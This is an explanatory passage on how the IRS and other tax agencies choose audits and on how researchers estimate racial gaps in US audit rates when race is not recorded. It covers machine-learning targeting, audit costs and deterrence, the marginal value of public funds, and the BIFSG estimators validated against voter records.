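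For monotonicity, Black and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and applied the condition to the choice of audits. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under fixed limits, selected the returns with the highest total probability of error while giving no income group more audits than the next group up. This cost only $50 million in revenue. Errors were easiest to predict in the fourth tenth of the income distribution, so the program placed as many audits there as it could and gave the richer groups the minimum that the condition allowed. As a result, every group from the fourth tenth upward had the same audit rate.

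### Why changing the prediction did more

Under the monotonicity condition, the top tenth by income received at least a tenth of all audits, or more than 110,000 a year, compared with none under the classifier alone. Revenue fell slightly, even though errors are largest in that group, because the program still chose the returns most likely to have an error above $200. It ranked a wealthy person who almost certainly owed another $400 ahead of one who had a 60% chance of owing another $50,000.

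A constraint of this kind determines how many audits each income group gets, but the score still determines which people in the group to audit. Regression changes both the number of audits per group and the people selected. It ranks a person who may owe $50,000 above one who owes $400, and it sends more audits to high-income groups because large errors are more common there. The random forest regression came close to monotonicity without a constraint and raised 3.4 times as much as the constrained classifier.

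Regression still found only about a third of what the oracle would have found. It was also the most expensive option, at $500 million a year in examiners' time, compared with $80 million for the random forest classifier. Its advantage depends on the agency being able to pay for those audits and disappeared when the researchers fixed the budget in dollars.

### Limits of the evidence

Black and colleagues had the IRS's data but not its selection models, so their linear discriminant only approximates the DIF score. They can simulate the effect of changing the objective, but they can't show how much of the IRS's actual audit pattern the choice of objective explains.

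The results may also depend on a small number of returns. A quarter of the sample is about 18,000 returns, and selecting 0.644% of those gives about 116. The actual number varies by model because each return represents a different number of taxpayers, but it is small for estimating billions of dollars. The tables give no margins of error. The contrast between classification and regression is more reliable than any single revenue figure because it is large and appears with both random forests and gradient boosting.

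Random audits also miss some evasion by the richest taxpayers. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes similar gaps in the IRS's estimates of unpaid tax. Because data are lacking, the estimates don't fully cover foreign income, digital assets or income that passes through partnerships and similar businesses. A model trained on audits that miss such income will give too low a score to people who hide it. Black and colleagues also capped the most extreme 1% of errors at each end, which further reduces the largest ones. Both problems suggest the experiment understates how much tax the richest taxpayers leave unpaid, though an agency would need more thorough audits to collect it.

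The experiment doesn't establish that audit rates should rise with income. That would take a welfare analysis that counts more than revenue, as the rule Caspi and colleagues derived does, and that also considers alternatives such as higher penalties. The researchers say such an analysis might not favor audit rates that rise with every increase in income. They also didn't separate overclaimed credits from other unpaid tax, a distinction that matters for racial disparities.

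### Later evidence from the IRS and other countries

The IRS saw a similar trade-off in one of its pilots, a model for selecting individual returns that it began developing in about January 2020. In tests, the model produced more dollars per hour of examination but also a higher no-change rate. TIGTA reported in May 2025 that IRS management had not decided whether to use it. The IRS commissioner had told Congress in 2024 that artificial intelligence could reduce the number of audits that find nothing.

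The pilot doesn't directly test classification against regression. The IRS trained the model on current returns instead of past audit results, and TIGTA withheld the details. But one of TIGTA's suggestions was to add an algorithm that accounts for how much additional tax an audit might bring in.

In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues trained a random forest to predict how much tax the owners of small unincorporated businesses in Italy had evaded. They had no random audits to learn from, so they relied on the tax agency's five-year window for auditing a return. They removed the 10% of early audits with the lowest predicted evasion and replaced them with returns that the agency had passed over at first but audited in the fourth or fifth year, for which they knew the results. The swap increased detected evasion by 39%.

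They then checked how much of this gain depended on moving audits between income groups, citing the concern that Black and colleagues had raised. When each replacement had to come from the same tenth of taxable income as the return it replaced, the gain fell by more than half, to 18%. Better predictions of the amount were therefore useful even with the income mix held fixed. All their models predicted amounts, so the study can't show how a classifier would have done.

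The size of an error can mean the amount owed or the amount recovered. In the Italian data, business owners who owe large amounts often don't pay them on time, so Battaglini and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much the agency would recover.

| Replacements chosen by | Change in evasion detected | Change in money recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted evasion | +39% | +10% |
| Predicted recovery | +8% | +29% |

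Black and colleagues counted the full adjustment as revenue. If high earners in the United States are also less likely to pay what an audit finds they owe, regression's real advantage would be smaller than the difference between $10.22 billion and $3.05 billion.

In a looser parallel from Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021), in *How to target enforcement at scale?*, reported that the two methods uncovered similar rates of evasion, but that the inspectors picked larger firms and so their audits produced more in fines. In a later paper on the experiment, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, they found that the audits chosen by the algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors and were less likely to take place.

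In some countries, the chance of an error is of little use for choosing audits because nearly everyone has one. Pakistan selected firms for audit completely at random over a three-year period, and 80% of those audited turned out to be evading tax. Lacoste and Farooq (2024), in *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning*, therefore rank audits by their cost to society, which comes closer to the welfare analysis missing from the American experiment. For a given set of audits, they calculate:

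Σ(Rᵢ + Bᵢ) / Σ(Rᵢ − Cᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the revenue from auditing person i, including changes in the tax that person pays in later years. Bᵢ is the audit's burden on the taxpayer, and Cᵢ is its cost to the government. A result of 1.13 means taxpayers lose $1.13 for every dollar the government gains. The calculation can also use income weights, so that a burden on a poor person counts more than the same burden on a rich one. In the paper's simulations, choosing audits this way reduced the cost to society of each dollar raised by 40% to 57%, while collecting more revenue than Pakistan's actual audits.

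## Audit costs, revenue per dollar and deterrence

Ranking returns by the predicted size of the error sent more audits to high-income taxpayers and raised far more money, but it required the agency to spend about four times as much on audits as it had been. When Black and colleagues held spending at $125 million a year and ranked returns by revenue per dollar spent, almost all the audits went to people with low incomes. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) seems to find the opposite, estimating that another dollar spent on audits brings in more than $12 from people above the 90th percentile of income and about $5 from people below the median.

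Both results can be true, because the two teams looked at different kinds of audit and counted costs differently.

### Spending $125 million

The $125 million is an estimate of the average annual cost of IRS audits from 2010 to 2014. Black and colleagues estimated the cost of each audit by multiplying the examiner's hours by the examiner's hourly pay, then averaging the results over people with similar incomes who file similar forms. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

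They tried two ways of spending the audit budget. The first ranked returns by the model's prediction, either the chance of an error or its size, and audited down the list until the budget ran out. The second ranked them by the prediction divided by the cost of the audit, which is the rule that solves the knapsack problem.

| Model | No-change rate, prediction only | Adjustments, prediction only | No-change rate, prediction divided by cost | Adjustments, prediction divided by cost |
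|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant (chance of an error) | 22% | $2.3 billion | 33% | $18.8 billion |
| Random forest (chance of an error) | 4% | $3.7 billion | 29% | $19.0 billion |
| Random forest (size of the error) | 30% | $2.2 billion | 35% | $21.1 billion |
| Oracle | 0% | $12.0 billion | 0% | $41.0 billion |

Dividing the three models' predictions by audit cost raised five to ten times as much revenue, mainly because the agency could do many more audits by choosing cheap ones. A simple EITC audit costs about $23, so $125 million pays for 5.4 million of them, compared with 1,125,000 audits in the experiments that fixed the number.

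Once the ranking included audit cost, the agency's choice of model hardly mattered. If the cheapest audit has an expected adjustment of $3,000, an audit that costs 41 times as much needs an expected adjustment of $123,000 to rank equally. Few predictions differ by a factor of 41, so the returns that are cheap to audit come first under every model.

The simulated audits selected people with much the same incomes as the IRS's real audits did in 2014, and the researchers suggest that a tight budget may help explain the real pattern. They also point out that audits of low-income people are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to do them by mail and to treat a failure to reply as an admission of error. Ranking audits by revenue per dollar treats the costs that result from those choices as fixed.

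The $21.1 billion is probably too high. The simulation uses the costs of ordinary audits, many of them done by mail, but the errors found in line-by-line research audits. An examiner who spends an hour checking where a child lived won't discover that the parent also runs an unreported business. This mismatch favors the returns that the IRS audits by mail, because ordinary audits of those returns cover the least.

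### What an in-person audit costs and collects

Boning and colleagues estimated the financial return on about 710,000 in-person audits of individual tax returns for 2010 to 2014. They left mail audits out of their main analysis because those have a different cost structure and cover fewer issues. The IRS did about 4.2 million mail audits of returns for the same years, so the main results cover roughly one audit in seven.

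Internal IRS accounts that researchers had not used before give the cost of the average in-person audit. The examiner worked 28.7 hours at $38.17 an hour, which comes to $1,097. Other labor costs, such as training, managers and employee benefits, added $2,115. Offices and computers added $1,103, and central management added $1,593. Appeals and collection brought the total to $6,418, almost six times the examiner's pay for the hours on the case.

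Revenue here means money the IRS actually received, including penalties and interest. The average audit brought in $13,930, after an adjustment for the delay in receiving the money. Less than half of it arrived during the audit, and a similar amount came later through collections. Dividing $13,930 by the cost of $6,418 gives an average return of $2.17 per dollar spent.

| Taxpayer's income | Cost of an audit | Money collected | Average return per dollar | Return on an added dollar | The same, with later tax payments |
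|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $4,984 | $0.96 | $1.31 | about $5 |
| 70th to 80th percentile | $5,221 | $8,270 | $1.58 | $2.17 | $9.06 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $6,863 | $14,973 | $2.18 | $2.99 | $12.48 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $95,491 | $6.29 | $8.63 | too uncertain |

Auditing someone in the top 0.1% costs about three times as much as auditing someone in the bottom half but collects 19 times as much. In-person audits of the bottom half bring in slightly less than they cost unless they also lead people to pay more tax later.

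### The return on an additional audit

Additional audits may bring in less than the average audit if the agency has already picked the best cases. To test this at the IRS, Boning and colleagues looked at what happened when the agency did fewer audits. Between the 2010 and 2014 tax years, the overall audit rate fell by about 40%, and the in-person rate fell from 0.21% to 0.11%.

The average return on audits barely changed as the IRS did fewer of them. In-person audits collected $11.00 for each dollar of examiner pay in 2010 and $11.20 in 2014, and the return was also stable within income groups. If the IRS had dropped its least productive audits, the average would have gone up more. A general fall in tax evasion could have hidden an improvement in selection, but random audits showed no such fall. The dropped audits therefore seem to have been about as productive as the ones that remained.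 IRS officials told the researchers that the agency aims for compliance across the whole tax system and that its mandate isn't only to maximize revenue.

An additional audit costs less than the average audit because it doesn't add to central management costs, which the researchers treated as fixed and which make up 27% of the total. Excluding those costs raises the return per dollar spent on auditing the 90th to 99th percentile from $2.18 to $2.99 ($2.18 ÷ 0.73).

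These figures describe a return to roughly the audit levels of 2010, with the same selection methods. They don't show what would happen if the IRS did ten times as many audits of wealthy people. They also leave out the initial expense of hiring new examiners, who bring in little revenue while they train.

### What people pay in later years

People may report more of their income after an audit. Economists call this specific deterrence, and it accounts for most of the $12.

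The researchers measured it with random audits of returns for 2006 to 2014, because ordinary audits target people who already look suspicious. They matched each person audited with the person closest in income who was in the same sampling group and tax year but had not been selected. They then followed the taxes both paid for up to 14 years.

The audited group paid about $300 a year more in tax, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing. With future payments discounted at 3% a year, the extra tax was worth $3,258 per audit, or 3.2 times the $1,026 that the average audit raised initially. Including it multiplies the revenue per dollar spent on audits by 4.2, from $2.99 to about $12.50.

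DeBacker, Heim, Tran and Yuskavage, who had studied some of the same audits, found that people in the top fifth of incomes paid less tax after an audit. Boning and colleagues attribute this to a missing adjustment for the time since the audit. People with unusually high incomes one year tend to earn less in later years, so part of the drop in tax found in the earlier study came from that decline rather than from the audit.

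The average effect is fairly well established, but its size at each income level is not. When the researchers split taxpayers into 12 income groups, the margin of error included zero for five groups, two of which made up the top 1%. For the 90th to 99th percentile, the estimate was 6.3 times the initial revenue, with a range from 2.1 to 10.5. The figures of $5 and $12 therefore use the average multiplier of 3.2 for everyone.

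They also rest on the assumption that later payments grow in proportion to what the audit finds. The random audits found about $1,000 on average, while ordinary in-person audits collect nearly $14,000. If a person caught owing $14,000 changes behavior only a little more than one caught owing $1,000, the multiplier for ordinary audits should be much smaller. As a check, the researchers matched people who had ordinary in-person audits with similar people who hadn't, and got a multiplier of about 2.5. That would reduce the $12.50 to about $10.50.

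The researchers measured later tax payments after subtracting the EITC, which creates a further problem at low incomes. If an audit discourages an eligible worker from claiming the credit again, as some audits appear to do, the calculation counts the lost credit as a gain in revenue.

### Why the two findings differ

Deterrence explains little of the conflict. Applying the same deterrence multiplier to every group raises each group's return by the same proportion, so high-income audits still have a higher return than low-income ones.

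The type of audit matters much more. The cheap audits that dominate the $125 million simulation are mostly mail audits, which Boning and colleagues excluded. The low-income audits in their main results were done in person and cost more than $5,000 each. Both teams could therefore be right, since auditing low-income people could be a bargain by mail but a poor investment in person.

Dividing the money collected by the full cost of an audit, rather than by the examiner's pay alone, also changes the ranking considerably. Boning and colleagues separately calculated the full cost of the average mail audit. The examiner spends 1.41 hours on it and earns $31, but managers, computers, offices and other expenses bring the total to $564.

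| Audit | Examiner pay | Full cost | Money collected | Collected per dollar of examiner pay | Collected per dollar of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mail, average | $31 | $564 | $1,204 | $39 | $2.13 |
| In person, average | $1,097 | $6,418 | $13,930 | $13 | $2.17 |
| In person, bottom half | $1,020 | $5,218 | $4,984 | $5 | $0.96 |
| In person, top 0.1% | $2,948 | $15,170 | $95,491 | $32 | $6.29 |

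Black and colleagues measured revenue per dollar of examiner pay. By that measure, the average mail audit raises more than even an audit of someone in the top 0.1%. When all costs are counted, it raises about as much per dollar as the average in-person audit and only a third as much as an audit of the very rich.

Which costs an agency should count depends on the decision. A manager whose offices, software and staff are in place for the year mostly needs to decide how to use the examiners' time. A legislature deciding how large the agency should be also has to pay for buildings and managers. If only central management is fixed, the figures imply that an added dollar collects about $3.20 when spent on mail audits and $2.90 when spent on in-person audits, a difference too small to decide between them.

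The average mail audit may also differ from an audit of an EITC claim. The overhead figures come from the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed, but a different division audits EITC claims, and it does so before paying the refund. The IRS then has nothing to collect afterward, so these audits may return more than $2.13 per dollar.

The remaining difference between the studies is that Black and colleagues counted every dollar of error as revenue, while Boning and colleagues counted only money received. The simulation's best result works out to $169 per dollar of examiner pay, more than four times the $39 that real mail audits collected. Unpaid bills explain some of that gap. Better selection and the use of research audits to measure errors probably explain some too, but neither study shows how much each contributes.

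### The marginal value of public funds

Revenue per dollar treats the agency's costs as the only costs. The marginal value of public funds (MVPF) also includes the loss to the taxpayer. It is the ratio Lacoste and Farooq used to compare sets of audits in Pakistan:

MVPF = (R + B) / (R − C)

As before, R is revenue, including later payments, B is the taxpayer's burden and C is the agency's cost. The top of the fraction is what the taxpayer would pay to avoid the audit, and the bottom is the revenue the government has left after paying for the audit, so a lower ratio is better.

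Boning and colleagues based their estimate of the burden on taxpayers on an IRS survey, which put the average taxpayer's time and expenses in an in-person audit at $3,198. This is about 50 cents for each dollar the agency spends, and they used the same 50 cents at every income. A dollar spent auditing people between the 20th and 30th income percentiles raises $4.78. Taxpayers lose that amount plus the 50 cents, or about $5.27 after rounding, and the government gains $3.78 after subtracting the dollar it spent. Dividing the taxpayers' loss by the government's gain gives a marginal value of public funds (MVPF) of 1.40. For the 90th to 99th percentiles, taxpayers lose $12.98 and the government gains $11.48, so the MVPF is 1.13.

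Holding the burden at a fixed share of cost has an effect that is easy to miss. If r is revenue per dollar (R/C) and b is burden per dollar (B/C), the formula becomes:

MVPF = 1 + (1 + b) / (r − 1)

If b is the same for everyone and audits bring in more than they cost, a higher r always means a lower MVPF, so the MVPF ranks audits in the same order as revenue per dollar. Using the MVPF can change who gets audited only if the burden varies separately from the agency's cost, or if a dollar lost by one person matters more than a dollar lost by another.

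An analyst multiplies each group's MVPF by a welfare weight to account for how much a dollar matters to that group. In this case, moving audits from the lower-income group to the higher-income group improves welfare unless a dollar matters at least 1.23 times as much to the higher-income group. Most people would say a dollar matters less to that group, which strengthens the case for auditing it.

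The MVPF can also be used to compare audits with tax increases. Raising taxes on high earners typically costs them $1.50 to $2 for each dollar the government gains, because they respond in ways that reduce the tax they owe. Auditing them raises the same dollar at a lower cost. Boning and colleagues found that this cost would still be lower for the top 0.1% even if audits were 50 times as burdensome as they assumed.

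The results for low incomes depend heavily on deterrence. If audits led to no later payments, the MVPF for the 20th to 30th percentiles would be about 11.7 instead of 1.40, because the government would net only 14 cents for each dollar it spent. The MVPF for the 90th to 99th percentiles would be about 1.75.

### Choosing individual audits in Pakistan

Boning and colleagues compared income groups, while Lacoste and Farooq tried to choose individual taxpayers. They trained causal forests, which are related to random forests but predict how an action affects each person, on data from Pakistan's random audits. A causal forest looks for groups of similar taxpayers in which audited people later paid much more, or much less, than those who were not audited.

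A tax agency that only minimized MVPF might audit just one person, who owes a large amount and costs almost nothing to examine. In their 2024 draft, Lacoste and Farooq therefore required the selected audits to raise at least as much as the real audits of 2017. The predicted MVPF fell from 4.35 to 2.63, or to 2.78 when they also limited spending. The fall to 2.63 is the 40% reduction in the cost to society described earlier. The 57% reduction is less meaningful because it compares an income-weighted result with an unweighted actual figure.

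Lacoste and Farooq (2026), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, simplified the method by giving each taxpayer a score. With slightly different symbols, it is:

θᵢ = (ηᵢWᵢ + λ(Mᵢ + Fᵢ)) / Cᵢ

Mᵢ is the money the audit recovers immediately, Fᵢ is the change in the person's future taxes, and Cᵢ is the audit's cost. Wᵢ is what the audit is worth to the taxpayer, normally a negative number. The weight ηᵢ sets the value of a dollar to that person, and λ sets its value to the government. The agency audits the people with the highest scores.

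In the first year after random selection ended, Pakistan's audit program raised only an estimated 21 cents for each dollar it spent, according to Lacoste and Farooq, while their method would have raised $3.59. They estimate that the real program lost about $1,700 per audit and that their method would have gained about $2,800.

They also found that the audits that recover the most money immediately are not the ones that raise the most revenue in the long run. Suppose auditing a shopkeeper recovers $5,000 but drives the business into the informal economy, where it pays $3,000 less tax in later years. Auditing a pharmacist recovers only $1,000, but the pharmacist then pays $4,000 more. An agency seeking the largest adjustment would choose the shopkeeper and end up with $2,000 instead of $5,000. Lacoste and Farooq report some evidence that audits do push people into the informal sector when they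 uncover a lot of evasion. If this also happens elsewhere, it is a mistake to assume that later payments rise in proportion to the initial adjustment.

Other research from Pakistan casts doubt on whether audits deter evasion at all. Best, Shah and Waseem (2021) studied random audits of firms that file value-added tax returns and found no effect on any of more than ten later outcomes. Best reports in *A Bird in the Hand* that the government recovered only 22% of the unpaid tax the audits detected. The largest firms owed the most but were also the most expensive to audit, so the net benefit was highest for firms around the 90th percentile of size. These results concern firms and a different tax, so they don't contradict the American estimates, but they are a reason not to apply a multiplier of 3.2 in another country.

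### Costs and effects outside the calculations

The MVPF accounts for the taxpayer's own costs only roughly. The 50-cent rule assigns a larger burden to people whose audits take the IRS more time, so wealthy people appear to bear the largest burden. For the average mail audit, the rule would give a burden of about $280, regardless of how long a family waited for its refund. The 2024 draft on Pakistan had no local figures, so it used the same American survey, converted into rupees.

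None of these estimates includes general deterrence, the effect of audits on people who are not audited. Boning and colleagues say their estimated returns may be too low for this reason. General deterrence could also change the ranking of mail and in-person audits. Suppose every audit, whether by mail or in person, leads other people to pay a total of $2,000 more. The average mail audit would then return $5.68 per dollar of full cost and the average in-person audit $2.48. If the effect instead grew in proportion to the money collected, the ranking would stay the same.

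The evidence on deterrence from Pakistan is also discouraging. When the government replaced random selection with a public rule for choosing which firms to audit, Best found no sign that firms responded to the change in their chance of being audited. For the United States, Black and colleagues leave open whether an agency that pursues only large errors would also have to audit some small ones, so that taxpayers with small errors don't conclude they won't be audited.

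## Measuring racial differences in audit rates when race is not recorded

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so researchers can't calculate audit rates by race directly from tax returns, as they can for income. Elzayn and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black and compared those probabilities with audit records. This gave them only a range for the audit disparity, the difference between two groups' audit rates.

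### Estimating race from names and neighborhoods

The researchers used a method called Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It combines a person's first name (F), surname (S) and census block group (G), a neighborhood of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. If B is 1 for a Black person and 0 for anyone else, Bayes' rule gives:

Pr(B = 1 | F, S, G) = N₁ / (N₁ + N₀)

where Nⱼ = Pr(B = j) × Pr(G | B = j) × Pr(S | B = j) × Pr(F | B = j)

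N₁ is the probability that a randomly chosen person is Black and has this first name, surname and neighborhood. N₀ is the probability that a randomly chosen person is not Black and has the same first name, surname and neighborhood.

For example, about 12% of Americans are Black, so the odds that a random person is Black are 12 to 88. Suppose a woman's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, and her surname is three times as common. Suppose also that a Black person is five times as likely as anyone else to live in her block group. Multiplying the odds by 2 × 3 × 5 gives 360 to 88, or a probability of about 80% that she is Black.

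The multiplication is correct only if first name, surname and neighborhood are independent among people of the same race:

Pr(G, S, F | B) = Pr(G | B) × Pr(S | B) × Pr(F | B)

This is a strong assumption, and Elzayn and colleagues expect it to fail in practice. For instance, relatives often live near each other, so a surname can be much more common in one neighborhood than race alone would predict.

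The first-name data came from mortgage applications, the surname data from the 2010 census, and the neighborhood data from a Census Bureau survey. The researchers had all three for 73% of returns and used whatever they had for the rest. On joint returns, they estimated the race of the primary filer only. They counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black, even those who also identify as Black.

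The average probability was 12.2%, which matches the Black share of the population. Most taxpayers were easy to classify, since 77% had a probability of 10% or less and 4.4% had one of 90% or more. A simple label would often be wrong for the others. In a test on people whose race was known, labeling everyone above 50% as Black would have missed about a third of Black taxpayers, and about a third of those labeled Black would not have been Black. Elzayn and colleagues used the probabilities instead of labels.

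### Two ways to calculate the gap

Let pᵢ be the estimated probability that taxpayer i is Black. As before, aᵢ is 1 if the IRS audits the return and 0 if it doesn't. The probabilistic estimator splits each return between the two groups. A taxpayer with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one:

D_prob = Σpᵢaᵢ / Σpᵢ − Σ(1 − pᵢ)aᵢ / Σ(1 − pᵢ)

The linear estimator fits a straight line through the data, with the probability of being Black on the horizontal axis and audits on the vertical axis. The height of the line at p = 0 is the estimated audit rate for non-Black taxpayers, and its height at p = 1 is the rate for Black taxpayers. The gap between them is the slope of the line:

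D_lin = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

Here ā and p̄ are averages over all taxpayers.

An invented example with two neighborhoods shows how far apart the results can be.

| Neighborhood | Returns | Probability of being Black | Audits | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 1,000 | 0.8 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Westside | 1,000 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6% |

With the probabilistic estimator:

- Black taxpayers: (0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 6) / (800 + 100) = 16.6 / 900 = 1.84%
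- Other taxpayers: (0.2 × 20 + 0.9 × 6) / (200 + 900) = 9.4 / 1,100 = 0.85%

The gap is 0.99 percentage points. The linear estimator instead gives a gap of 2.0 points, because the audit rate rises by 1.4 points as the estimated probability that a taxpayer is Black rises by 0.7, and 1.4 / 0.7 = 2.0. The fitted line runs from 0.4% for non-Black taxpayers to 2.4% for Black taxpayers.

The two estimates always have the same relationship:

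D_prob = D_lin × Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

In the example, the fraction is 0.1225 / 0.2475, or about 0.49. If names and neighborhoods identified race perfectly, every probability would be 0 or 1, the fraction would equal 1, and the two estimates would agree. In the national data, the fraction was about 0.6.

### When the true gap lies between the estimates

Suppose someone later learns the race of every taxpayer in the two neighborhoods and finds this:

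| Neighborhood | Audits of Black taxpayers | Audits of other taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 18 of 800 (2.25%) | 2 of 200 (1.00%) |
| Westside | 2 of 100 (2.00%) | 4 of 900 (0.44%) |
| Both | 20 of 900 (2.22%) | 6 of 1,100 (0.55%) |

The true gap is 1.68 points. The probabilistic estimate is too low because it counts 80% of Eastside's audits, or 16, as audits of Black taxpayers, when the real number was 18. The linear estimate is too high because it treats the whole difference between the neighborhoods as a difference between races. But non-Black taxpayers also had a higher audit rate in Eastside than in Westside, perhaps because people in Eastside have lower incomes.

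Elzayn and colleagues proved that these two errors account for the whole difference between each estimate and the true gap, D, if the race probabilities are accurate and the sample is large:

D_prob = D − E[Cov(a, B | p)] / Var(B)

D_lin = D + E[Cov(a, p | B)] / Var(p)

A covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Cov(a, B | p) is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same predicted probability. Cov(a, p | B) is positive if, among people of the same race, the audit rate rises with the predicted probability. If both covariances are positive on average, the true gap lies between the two estimates, as in the example. If both are negative, the true gap still lies between the estimates, but the linear estimate is the lower one. If one covariance is positive and the other negative, both estimates are too high or both are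 too low.

There were reasons to expect both to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried EITC claimants may face a higher risk of audit because of the credit's rules about children. Names and addresses don't fully reveal marital status, so some difference would remain between people with the same predicted probability. Other studies have found that Black Americans with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, and audit rates are higher in some lower income ranges.

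The range depends heavily on these conditions. Without them, the gap in the example could range from −2.4 points, if all 26 audits were of other taxpayers, to 2.9 points, if all were of Black taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues report that an existing method without such conditions couldn't even establish which group the IRS audited more.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* instead proposes assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. Researchers then don't need to know the sign of each covariance. For audits, the assumption would fail if some surnames were more common among, say, poorer families in ways that the data didn't capture.

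### Checking against voter records

Until 1993, North Carolina required people to report their race when they registered to vote, and it has been optional since. Treasury staff matched the state's voter file to tax records by name and address, first looking for exact matches and then allowing small differences. They matched about 2.5 million people, or 47% of the state's taxpayers. The tests of the covariances used 1.6 million of these records.

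Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants, and were unlikely to be due to chance. Weighting the sample to resemble the country gave similar results. But among people who didn't claim the EITC, the researchers couldn't tell whether the audit rate rose with the predicted probability within each race, so the linear estimate may not be an upper limit for that group.

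The voter records also make it possible to compare the estimates directly with the true gap. The estimates below use race probabilities that the researchers corrected to fit the North Carolina records.

| North Carolina sample | Probabilistic estimate | True gap | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| EITC claimants | 1.2 points | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |

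The covariances were similar in six other states, though the researchers had only 2023 voter files for these and matched 23% to 39% of taxpayers. All seven states are in the South, and everyone in the test was registered to vote, so the conditions could still fail in other regions or among people who aren't registered.

### The size of the gap

These are the national estimates for 2014. The gaps and ratios in the table come from unrounded rates.

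| Taxpayers | Estimator | Black | Non-Black | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Probabilistic | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| All | Linear | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.34 | 4.7 |
| EITC claimants | Probabilistic | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.96 | 2.9 |
| EITC claimants | Linear | 3.7% | 0.8% | 2.90 | 4.4 |
| Everyone else | Probabilistic | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Everyone else | Linear | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.18 | 1.6 |

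The study's main finding is a range, from 2.9 to 4.7, set by the two ratios for all taxpayers. In percentage points, the gap was widest among EITC claimants and small among everyone else. The true gap for people who didn't claim the credit may be somewhat larger than the estimates, since in the North Carolina sample it was 0.20 points, or 0.27 after weighting.

Nearly all of the gap came from mail audits. The IRS audited Black and non-Black taxpayers in person at similar rates. A mail audit takes a taxpayer about 30 hours on average, so the gap in mail audits means 24 to 40 extra hours for every 100 Black taxpayers, assuming audits take both groups equally long. Among EITC claimants, audits selected by the Dependent Database (DDb) accounted for 78.5% of the gap.

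The gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers was largest among unmarried men who claimed the EITC and had dependents. In this group, the rate for Black men was more than 4 percentage points higher than for other men, even by the probabilistic estimate, and both rates were at least about ten times the national average. The gap was smaller among unmarried women, married couples who filed jointly and unmarried men without dependents, although Black taxpayers in these groups still had considerably higher audit rates. Among claimants with more than $25,000 in business receipts, the gap was 0.70 to 1.15 percentage points, less than half the gap among other claimants.

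With so many returns, the usual confidence interval for the overall probabilistic estimate is narrow, from 0.81 to 0.82 points. But it leaves out the uncertainty in the race probabilities. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, warn that standard software can make estimates look more precise than they are for this reason. When Elzayn and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their data, the intervals widened to 0.73 to 0.91 points for the probabilistic estimate and 1.17 to 1.46 points for the linear one.

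The estimated race probabilities can be biased, which is a separate problem from sampling uncertainty. *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) found that BIFSG overstates the chance that non-White people are White and therefore understates racial differences in the EITC. Elzayn and colleagues saw some signs that BIFSG underestimated how many EITC claimants were Black, and they repeated their analysis with other ways of estimating race.

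| Method | Gap among all taxpayers | Gap among EITC claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.81 to 1.34 | 1.96 to 2.90 |
| Only returns with full name and neighborhood data | 0.81 to 1.27 | 2.14 to 3.00 |
| Income and marital status added | 1.02 to 1.55 | 2.03 to 2.82 |
| Probabilities corrected with North Carolina data | 0.77 to 1.62 | 1.84 to 3.48 |
| Neighborhood only | 0.70 to 1.74 | 1.62 to 3.50 |

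Estimating race from neighborhood alone avoids the assumption that names and neighborhoods are independent, but it gives a wider range because it predicts race less accurately. Every version shows a substantial gap, and the researchers found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

### How much of the gap arises among EITC claimants

The IRS could be auditing Black taxpayers more often simply because they are more likely to claim the EITC, which carries a higher audit rate for everyone. By the probabilistic estimate, 32% of Black taxpayers claimed it, compared with 17% of others. But if that were the whole explanation, the IRS would audit Black and non-Black claimants at the same rate.

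In their main breakdown, Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70% to 73% of the overall gap to racial differences in audit rates among EITC claimants. They attribute another 20% to 21% to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often, and most of the remainder to racial differences in audit rates among people who don't claim it.

These shares depend on how the researchers imagine removing the difference among claimants. Suppose the IRS audited all claimants at their current average rate of 1.44%. The rate for Black claimants would fall from 2.99%, and the rate for others would rise from 1.04%. Weighting each change by the share of the group that claims the credit gives the reduction in the overall gap:

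0.324 × (2.99 − 1.44) + 0.173 × (1.44 − 1.04) = 0.57 points

That is 70% of the 0.81-point gap. The IRS could also reach equal rates by changing only one group's rate.

| Change among EITC claimants | Share of gap removed, probabilistic | Share of gap removed, linear |
|---|---|---|
| Audit everyone at the current average rate | 70% | 73% |
| Lower the Black rate to the non-Black rate | 78% | 83% |
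| Raise the non-Black rate to the Black rate | 41% | 32% |

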